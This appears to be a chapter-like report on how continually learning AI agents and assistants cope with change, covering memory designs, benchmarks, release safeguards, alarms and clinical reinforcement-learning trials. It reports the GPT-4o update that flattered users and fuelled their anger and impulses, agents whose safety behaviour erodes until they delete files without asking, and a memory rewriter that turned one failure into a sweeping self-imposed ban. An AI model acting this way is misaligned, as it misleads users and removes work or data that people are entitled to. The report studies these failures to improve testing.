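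Repeating an old probe is a more efficient way to detect a change. Payoffs in this test have no noise, so a different payoff for the same case means the rule has changed. For most models, the agent identified the change more accurately in episodes with more repeated probes. This correlation doesn't prove that repetition helped, because early signs of a change may lead an agent to repeat more probes. An operator could still have an agent rerun a few fixed probes at regular intervals, repeating each several times if feedback is noisy.

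Wang and colleagues also asked the agents which measurements mattered and in which direction, once just before the change and again at the end. In 36.3% of eligible episodes, the agent gave identical answers, in effect reporting no change. The share was 12.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 21.9% for GPT-6 Sol and 65.6% for GPT-6 Luna.

Agents were better at spotting that a new measurement mattered than that the direction of a familiar one had reversed. They identified 33.5% of the replacements and 10.8% of the reversals. The scoring explains part of this difference, because an agent got credit for a reversal only if it knew the direction both before and after the change. In one episode, a slowdown on a production line at first called for stronger intervention, but after the change a speed-up did. GPT-6 Sol ran two probes that differed only in this trend, and the payoffs indicated the new direction.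 It correctly identified the new measurement but still reported the old direction at the end.

The timing of a change matters as much as its kind. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tested five models in a grid game with noisy observations, spreading hazards and shifting conditions. At each of three grid sizes, the best model won only 38% to 50% of games. Conditions shifted every 25 steps, and the agent's own actions became less reliable or more costly every 100 steps. But the four stronger models averaged 23 to 85 steps in the games they won, so most of their wins probably came before the 100-step change. The success rates are therefore weak evidence of how well these models adapt to that change. A test should place the change late enough for the agent to have learned a successful method, but early enough to leave time for recovery.

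### How people explore unfamiliar games

Comparing an agent with people can show whether its difficulty comes from the task itself. For *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) designed 20 text games with hidden and sometimes absurd rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion, but hard work doesn't. Players repeat each game for five or ten episodes, so they can use what they learned earlier.

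The researchers scaled scores so that 100 is roughly the best possible result. They compared agents with the student who had the highest peak score in each game, out of 21 to 30 students. These peaks averaged 84.3, while the best agent, Claude Opus 5 running in the coding tool Claude Code, averaged 81.8. The average student's peak was 43.6, lower than almost every agent's score.

The top three players also varied their actions more than the agents did. On a scale where 1 means identical sequences of actions, their consecutive episodes had an average similarity of 0.54, compared with 0.66 for agents. After their score dropped, they beat their previous best in the next episode 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents.

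These differences are weaker evidence than they seem. Li and colleagues chose the players for their high peak scores, which favours people who reached new personal bests. The agents were all versions of Claude Opus 5, and one of the six versions had no memory between episodes, so it had little basis for changing its approach. The recovery figure for people comes from only 39 drops in score, so chance could explain the difference.

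All the games kept the same hidden rules between episodes, but half changed the characters, objects or layout. These superficial changes help show whether a player has learned a rule or only a habit, because an agent that remembers what worked but not why can fail after them. In one game, the player chooses dishes for a king whose tastes stay the same while the menu changes. In three episodes of one run, GPT-5 Mini always served the first dish on the menu, although the king accepted some of these dishes and rejected others. Kimi K3 compared the dishes he accepted and worked out which flavours mattered. Because the hidden rules stayed the same, the games don't test recovery from a change in payoffs.

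### Agents that reuse stored successes

Many agents now carry experience from one task to the next in an external memory. They save a record of a successful task, retrieve it when a similar task arrives, and use it as an example. This resembles reinforcement because success makes an action more likely, but it changes the model's input rather than its weights. Unlike ordinary in-context adaptation, the memory lasts beyond the session, so a misleading result stored there can affect every similar task that follows.

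*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) examines experience following, an agent's tendency to produce a similar output when given a record of a similar task. This is useful if the old output was right and still applies. If it was wrong, the error spreads to similar tasks, whose results may also enter the memory. The paper proposes deleting records that the agent rarely retrieves and records that have led to poor results when used as examples. Deleting records that led to poor results can remove outdated ones, but only after they have caused some failures. Rarely retrieved records may include some that matter only in rare conditions, and these can be deleted too.

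An agent may also learn less from storing only its successes than from storing everything. Li and colleagues compared several kinds of memory in their games, using the same three models for each. The table shows average results for four of these kinds of memory.

| What the agent keeps between episodes | Average score | Improvement from early to late episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Full records of all episodes | 44.5 | +11.4 |
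| Written lessons from every episode | 41.2 | +10.0 |
| Workflows from successful episodes only | 34.6 | +0.8 |
| Nothing | 33.0 | −1.6 |

Agents that kept only successful workflows did barely better than those with no memory. Discarding failures may have hurt them, because an agent can learn from failures which actions to avoid and which ideas about the rules to reject, and in a hard game there may be few early successes to store. Turning records into workflows may also have contributed, since this comparison doesn't separate its effect from that of discarding failures.

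With Claude Opus 5, however, the average score was higher with EvoTest, which rewrites the agent's instructions after each episode, than with full records. But EvoTest also turned weak evidence into firm rules. In a game about making gems, one agent combined jade with opal and got slag. EvoTest later added an instruction never to try any combination of more advanced gems, including many the agent hadn't tested. The agent scored 83 out of a possible 791 points in each of the last three episodes.

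Errors can build up when a model keeps rewriting its own memory. Each rewrite starts from the previous version, so any detail it drops is missing from all later versions. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that memory can make an agent worse at the same problems the memory was built from. In one test, accuracy was 43.2% when a model rewrote existing entries and 64.0% when it could only add and delete them.

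An agent may relearn a faulty rule after it has been deleted. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a cycle they call error reproduction, in which a wrong rule shapes how the agent acts and the agent then draws the same rule from the records of those actions. They propose storing only the records and outcomes, and writing new guidance for each task when the agent needs it. In their experiments, this design had the highest overall success and the lowest average cost of model calls among the memory designs they compared. It should also help when the environment changes, because the agent can reinterpret old records in light of new ones.

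### When memories go out of date

A memory that was true when stored can become misleading later. *PACMI* (2026) points out that a search for relevant memories won't filter these out, because an outdated memory can still closely match the task. In a hypothetical case, an agent has a note that a company's reports go in a shared folder. After the company moves its reports elsewhere, the note is still the best match for a request to file one. PACMI tracks how memories depend on one another, so that new evidence against one can also cast doubt on others linked to it. It doesn't simply delete outdated memories, because they can still be useful, for instance for finding last year's reports.

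Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, built 400 scenarios to test whether agents notice outdated memories. Suppose that a user who always took the train to a Berlin office mentions a move to Oslo. The tests check three abilities:

- recognising that the old information no longer holds
- rejecting a question that assumes it does, such as which train to take to the Berlin office tomorrow
- using the new information without a reminder, for example when suggesting a restaurant for lunch

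Models often accepted outdated assumptions in a user's question. They also had difficulty detecting when one change, such as a move to a new city, made related memories invalid.

Up-to-date information helps only if the agent uses it. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the memory system retrieved the correct, latest value in 55 difficult test episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. Better retrieval barely helped. In a small pilot, adding outdated records caused statistically significant harm in only one of the memory designs tested, so the effect may depend strongly on the design.

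An agent's safety behaviour can also weaken as it accumulates memories. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found this even in agents built on leading models of the time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. They use "misevolution" for harmful changes that agents acquire while improving themselves. The memory of a successful run may leave out the risk the agent took. For example, an agent might delete old files without asking, finish quickly and store the run as a success. If it later does the same in a folder without backups, the files could be lost permanently.

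A team can measure how memory affects adaptation by running the same agent with and without it, both before and after a change. These success rates are invented:

| | Original environment | Altered environment | Adaptation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty memory | 70% | 55% | 15 points |
| Memory of past successes | 88% | 40% | 48 points |

Here memory adds 18 points while conditions stay the same and subtracts 15 after they change. It still improves average performance if fewer than about 55% of tasks take place under the new conditions. The first tasks after the change show only the initial drop, so the team should keep the test going while the agent stores new episodes and record how many tasks the agent with memory takes to catch up with the one without.

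## Checking, releasing and withdrawing updates

Tests in altered environments show how an agent handles change. A system that keeps learning also produces new versions, and its team has to decide whether to release each one to users. Six safeguards are common, and each has gaps.

| Safeguard | What it can find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on a fixed set of inputs | Lost skills, broken output, known hazards | Faults for which nobody has written a test |
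| Expert trial use | Odd behaviour that no test covers | Rare faults and harm that builds up over weeks |
| Small live comparison | A fall in the measures it records | Harm that leaves those measures unchanged or raises them |
| Staged release | Crashes, overloads and common faults | Harm that takes longer to appear than a stage lasts |
| Monitoring after release | Later falls in the same kinds of measure | Harm outside those measures |
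| Rollback to an earlier version | Nothing, but it shortens the harm | Damage already done, and faults that the earlier version shares |

Offline tests of conversational systems usually replay recorded messages, so they can't show how people would have reacted to the new version's replies.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had several of these safeguards in place when it released a faulty update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of the company's two accounts, describes how OpenAI tests many small training changes separately, combines them into one model and evaluates that model for release. During training, a weighted mix of reward signals scores each reply on matters such as correctness, safety and whether users like it.

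The April update changed the use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory (what it retains about a user) and the freshness of the data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who chat with each new model before release, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. The company weighed the favourable results against these testers' concerns and chose to launch, which it later called the wrong decision.

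- On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began the release, and it finished the next day.
- By Sunday 27 April, early use had made it clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation.
- On Monday 28 April, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

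The faulty version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The staged release gave little protection because it reached everyone in about a day, while OpenAI needed about three days to recognise the problem. A longer stage limited to 5% of users would have exposed far fewer people, but it might also have produced fewer complaints to alert OpenAI, and the A/B test had already failed to reveal the fault.

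### What OpenAI knows about the cause

OpenAI could establish from its own records which signals it added, which tests it ran, what the testers told it and when it acted. Its explanation of why the model became sycophantic is much less certain. Its "early assessment" is that the changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, may have caused the problem in combination. It believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift. It has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but has no evidence of a broad effect.

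OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, gives the simpler explanation that the company focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither account reports an experiment that repeated the training without the new signal from thumbs ratings, so that signal remains a plausible cause, but how much it contributed is unknown.

Harmless changes can cause harm when combined. As an invented example, suppose the primary reward scores an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while signals that favour agreement score the honest reply 0.3 and the flattering one 0.9.

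| Weight on signals that favour agreement | Reward for honest reply | Reward for flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.66 |

Two changes that each move 0.2 of the weight would both pass when tested separately, because honesty still gets the higher reward, but together they would give it the lower one. A team that tests changes one at a time therefore has to repeat the relevant tests on the combined model. In this case, OpenAI had no test for sycophancy.

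OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when it can't measure them precisely and the A/B results are good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to expert trial use, sometimes offer volunteers an early test version, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. In its earlier account, it promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily when using feedback.

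### What has emerged since

Press reports describe a clearer warning than OpenAI's accounts do. *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, The Decoder's summary of a *New York Times* investigation, says the team responsible for the model's tone found the new version too sycophantic and advised against releasing it. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. If the testers did identify the fault, the main failure was the decision to overrule them, but if they felt only a vague unease, the company also lacked a way to turn that unease into a test.

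The Decoder also reports that the version won its A/B tests because users came back more often, and that managers put such engagement measures first. People may return to a chatbot because it agrees with them, so replacing thumbs ratings with return visits is risky, even though return visits look like a better sign of lasting value.

The rollback restored the March version, which had sycophancy problems of its own. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, write that company leaders were already receiving puzzling emails in March from people who had had "incredible conversations" with ChatGPT. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, even though, as Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes, its Model Spec (its published rules for how models should behave) explicitly forbade it.

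By August 2025, OpenAI was training its models to be less sycophantic and testing them for it. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test messages, GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and the version that reasons at length 0.040, with lower scores being better. In early A/B tests, the main GPT-5 model gave sycophantic replies less often than GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

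These are large improvements, but OpenAI measured them itself and doesn't say how much the scoring used in testing differed from the scoring used as a reward. If both scoring methods miss the same forms of sycophancy, training can push the model toward those forms. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, raises this concern but accepts that subtler flattery is better than the obvious kind in the short term. A team can reduce the risk by keeping a second group of judges, with their own criteria, out of training.

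OpenAI still uses signals from users in some of its training. GPT-5 has a router that decides which model answers a request, and OpenAI trains it continuously on when users switch models, which replies they prefer and how often answers are correct. The correctness measure gives the router a reward that doesn't depend on users' approval.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* later introduced evaluation sets for related harms, including emotional reliance, to test a model launched in October 2025. OpenAI reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts reduced unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations by 65–80%.

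### The blind spot in a live comparison

If training on thumbs-up ratings works, the new version should earn more of them in a live comparison, whether it has become more useful or more flattering. A good result confirms that training raised the reward among real users, but it doesn't establish that the reward was the right one. Adding more users only makes the measured difference in ratings more precise. Meta's chatbot that said needless goodbyes would have passed such a test easily, because it received the most hearts.

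A live comparison can still reveal other faults, such as that a version is slow, that it crashes on certain phones, or that a gain predicted by a reward model doesn't appear among real people. When users share a limited resource, as Lyft's riders share drivers, the team needs a switchback design instead of two simultaneous groups.

The comparison needs at least one measure that training didn't use and that a suspected fault in the reward would make worse. Experts could grade a random sample of replies without knowing which version produced them. For a coding system, developers could check how much accepted code later needed repair. Those running the test should also decide beforehand how bad a result on these measures would block the release, since a large gain in the main measure makes it tempting to explain away a small decline in the others.

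### How many suggestions a comparison needs

For a yes/no outcome such as acceptance, the approximate number of observations needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates that the team wants to tell apart. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, which statisticians call 80% power. For a fall in acceptance from 30% to 25%, the calculation is

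7.85 × (0.21 + 0.1875) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,250 suggestions per group

One user's responses tend to resemble each other, so the team needs more suggestions than it would if the responses were independent. If each user sees 20 suggestions and the correlation between responses from the same user is 0.1, the team needs 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as many, or about 3,600 suggestions from 180 users. A product that shows a million suggestions a day and uses the new version for 1% of them would collect that many in about nine hours.

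Sample size therefore seldom limits the measurement of common outcomes. Even expert grading is affordable, because detecting a rise in flattering replies from 5% to 10% takes only about 430 independent graded replies per group. Time is a bigger constraint, because nine hours of data can't show whether users have regrets a month later and may not represent weekend use.

Rare harm is also harder to find. If a fault affects one conversation in 10,000, a sample of 3,600 conversations has a 70% chance of containing no case. If 500 million people each had one conversation a week, the fault would affect 50,000 of them weekly. Only targeted tests are likely to find it before release.

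### Alarms for a change after release

Payoffs can change at any time after a live comparison ends. A team could run a new significance test every hour, but at the 5% level it would get a false alarm about every 20 hours. An hour of data may also be too little to reveal a modest fall in payoffs. A cumulative-sum alarm instead adds up small shortfalls over time and goes off when the total passes a set threshold.

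Suppose that users normally accept 30% of suggestions and that the team wants to know if the rate falls to 25%. After every 100 suggestions, of which users accept a, the alarm updates a running total S:

S ← max(0, S + 27.5 − a)

The total starts at zero, and 27.5 is halfway between the normal number of acceptances and the number the team fears. While the rate is 30%, each batch lowers S by 2.5 on average, so it stays near zero. If the rate drops to 25%, each batch raises S by 2.5 on average, and the alarm sounds when S reaches a threshold. These are approximate averages for three thresholds, assuming that responses are independent:

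| Threshold | Batches until the alarm after a fall to 25% | Batches between false alarms at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 60 |
| 20 | 8.5 | 800 |
| 30 | 12.5 | 10,000 |

Each step up in the table's thresholds delays detection by about four batches but makes false alarms less frequent by a factor of more than ten. With 100 batches a day, a threshold of 30 detects the fall in about three hours and gives a false alarm about every 100 days. A threshold of 10 would detect it about two hours sooner but give a false alarm more than once a day, and staff would soon stop responding.

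The alarm detects the change the team designed it for. After a fall to 28%, S would still tend to drift downwards, so the alarm could stay silent for a long time. Daily or weekly patterns can set it off unless the team adjusts the normal rate for them. Watching more measures also produces more false alarms. With 20 independent measures and a threshold of 20 for each, a false alarm would occur about every 40 batches.

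An alarm triggered only by falls in users' ratings would also have missed GPT-4o's problem if those ratings rose. A second running total can track unexpected rises. A sudden jump in approval is a good reason to read some conversations, though it doesn't prove that anything is wrong.

Frequent releases can hide a gradual decline. Cursor, for example, deploys a new version of Composer if its test results are not significantly worse. Suppose a product releases five versions a day and each lowers the acceptance rate by 0.1 percentage points. Detecting each drop would take about 3.3 million suggestions per group, so every release would probably pass. After ten days, the acceptance rate would be five percentage points lower.

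A team can check whether updates are making a system worse by leaving a small random group of users on a version from several weeks ago. If acceptance falls only among users of the newer versions, the updates probably caused the drop. If it falls in both groups, the cause is probably a change outside the system.

### Rules fixed in advance in health trials

Some of the most detailed public records of monitoring an AI system as it learns in use come from clinical trials. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* that researchers in such trials often have to specify the learning algorithm and all its settings beforehand, because changing them midway can invalidate the results. The algorithm can still update the policy during the trial.

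Oralytics is a phone app that works with an electric toothbrush and encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush well. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes its main trial, which ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles. Each patient took part for 70 days. Twice a day, the algorithm decided whether to send a prompt, and every Sunday it updated its policy using everyone's data.

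Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, list the limits the team set beforehand. The probability of sending a prompt had to stay within a fixed range, away from 0 and 1, which guaranteed some exploration and made later analysis more reliable. Staff checked daily that nobody was getting too many or too few prompts. The team also saved the data and code version behind each policy. Any team needs these records to reconstruct how a faulty version arose.

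Three fallback rules covered technical failures:

- If the app couldn't get new instructions, it followed the latest schedule on the phone. The system prepared a schedule for the full length of the trial every morning.
- If the system couldn't prepare a schedule from the learned policy, it chose each prompt with a probability of 0.5.
- If data were missing or malformed, the system stored them but left them out of the policy update.

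A random choice is an acceptable fallback here because an extra reminder to brush does little harm. A system that sets drug doses would need a different fallback, such as a fixed dose that doctors have approved.

*Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions*, by Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), compares Oralytics with MiWaves, a 30-day trial of an app to reduce cannabis use among 122 young adults. Both teams ranked possible faults by urgency. Red faults harm participants' experience or the value of the data and need immediate attention. Yellow faults stop the algorithm from learning or choosing properly, but a fallback can keep the service running. Green faults only need documentation so that analysts can account for them.

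Many faults occurred. The Oralytics algorithm went down for two days in November 2023, affecting 23 participants, and for two days in January 2024, affecting 24. Their phones kept using the stored schedules. At another point, the number of participants grew until the system exceeded a limit on data requests and received empty responses.

The worst faults came from software around the algorithm. In Oralytics, the central controller didn't wait long enough for the prompt schedules and sent blank ones to some phones. The algorithm was working correctly, but staff noticed on a dashboard that few participants had prompts scheduled. A separate engineering fault made the data of 7 of the 79 participants unusable.

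In MiWaves, staff removed some fraudulent participants on the first day, but the algorithm's list still included them, so one person received the option meant for another. The computer also ran out of memory twice, which brought down the algorithm, the controller and the database. The team then added an automatic memory warning. It went off once later in the trial, and they added capacity in response.

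The Oralytics team had little time before the trial, so it built broad alerts, such as one for any failed communication with the controller. These were quick to set up, but staff had to trace each cause by hand. The MiWaves team spent longer on specific checks and could resolve faults faster.

An algorithm can run correctly without having learned anything real. In their analysis of the main trial, Trella and colleagues tested whether the algorithm's growing confidence in 16 kinds of situation could be due to chance. For each one, they simulated the trial 500 times with prompts that had no effect in that situation, and compared the simulated estimates with the real ones. The evidence that prompts helped looked real in the evening for people who had been brushing poorly, had received few prompts and hadn't opened the app the day before. In a similar morning situation with more prompts, the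 estimate had also risen during the trial, but the simulations produced much the same pattern by chance. A team could run this check before trusting a newly learned preference.

Trella and colleagues' monitoring rules defined failures of learning as technical ones, such as malformed inputs, and excluded causes such as a shift in the data. In *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026) later found a problem of this excluded kind. Oralytics timed its prompts by the usual brushing times participants gave at the start and never updated them. In 1,808 half-day periods with both a prompt and brushing, participants brushed before the prompt 47.6% of the time.

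No technical alert would have caught the prompts that arrived after brushing, because the system was delivering them as planned. The algorithm couldn't correct their timing either, since it controlled only whether to send a prompt. A daily count of these late prompts would have revealed the problem within weeks.

In a follow-up trial, the system now learns each person's brushing times. Among the first 20 participants to finish, 58.8% of scheduled prompt times fell within the three hours before brushing, compared with 48.8% for the times participants had provided themselves. This does not yet show that brushing improved. In the earlier trial's data, adaptive timing did worse than fixed times for at least one participant with a very irregular routine.
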